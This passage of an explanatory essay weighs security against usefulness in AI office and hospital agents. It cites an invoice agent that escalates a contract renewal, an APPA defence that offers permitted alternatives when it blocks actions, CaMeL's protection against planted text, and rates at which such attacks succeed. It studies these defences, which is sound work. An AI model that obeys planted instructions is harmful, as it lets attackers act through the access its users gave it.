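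One reply is that most office work is routine, so an agent can do it alone and pass the exceptions to a person. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent can pay for the renewal, but that would commit the company to a new contract. Under narrow permissions, it continues with the invoices and asks someone about the renewal. The time saved depends on the number of exceptions, and OpenAI, which sells agents, gives no figures.

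A defence can also refuse an action without ending the task. *APPA* (2026) tested a system that, when it blocks an action, offers the agent a permitted way to continue, such as getting another person's authorisation. On 20 simulated office workflows, the system stopped every attack. Without these alternatives, it still stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 35.0% of its work. Comparison agents without the restrictions completed 90–92.5%, and attacks on them succeeded 30–39.5% of the time. A defence may therefore reduce completed work largely because of how it handles refusals, which designers can improve without widening the agent's access.

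Better models may also reduce the loss of usefulness, since the two strongest models lost less under CaMeL than the average. But planted text seldom fooled those two models even without CaMeL. A hospital that uses one of them must, for now, choose between a small measured risk and a definite loss of usefulness. A hospital with a weaker model gets much more protection from CaMeL but loses more of the agent's usefulness.

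The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accept that security will reduce efficiency somewhat, and advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work. For many of the hospital's patients, a booking page that shows available appointments would be enough. It would not need access to their medical histories, and a patient's message could not give it new instructions.
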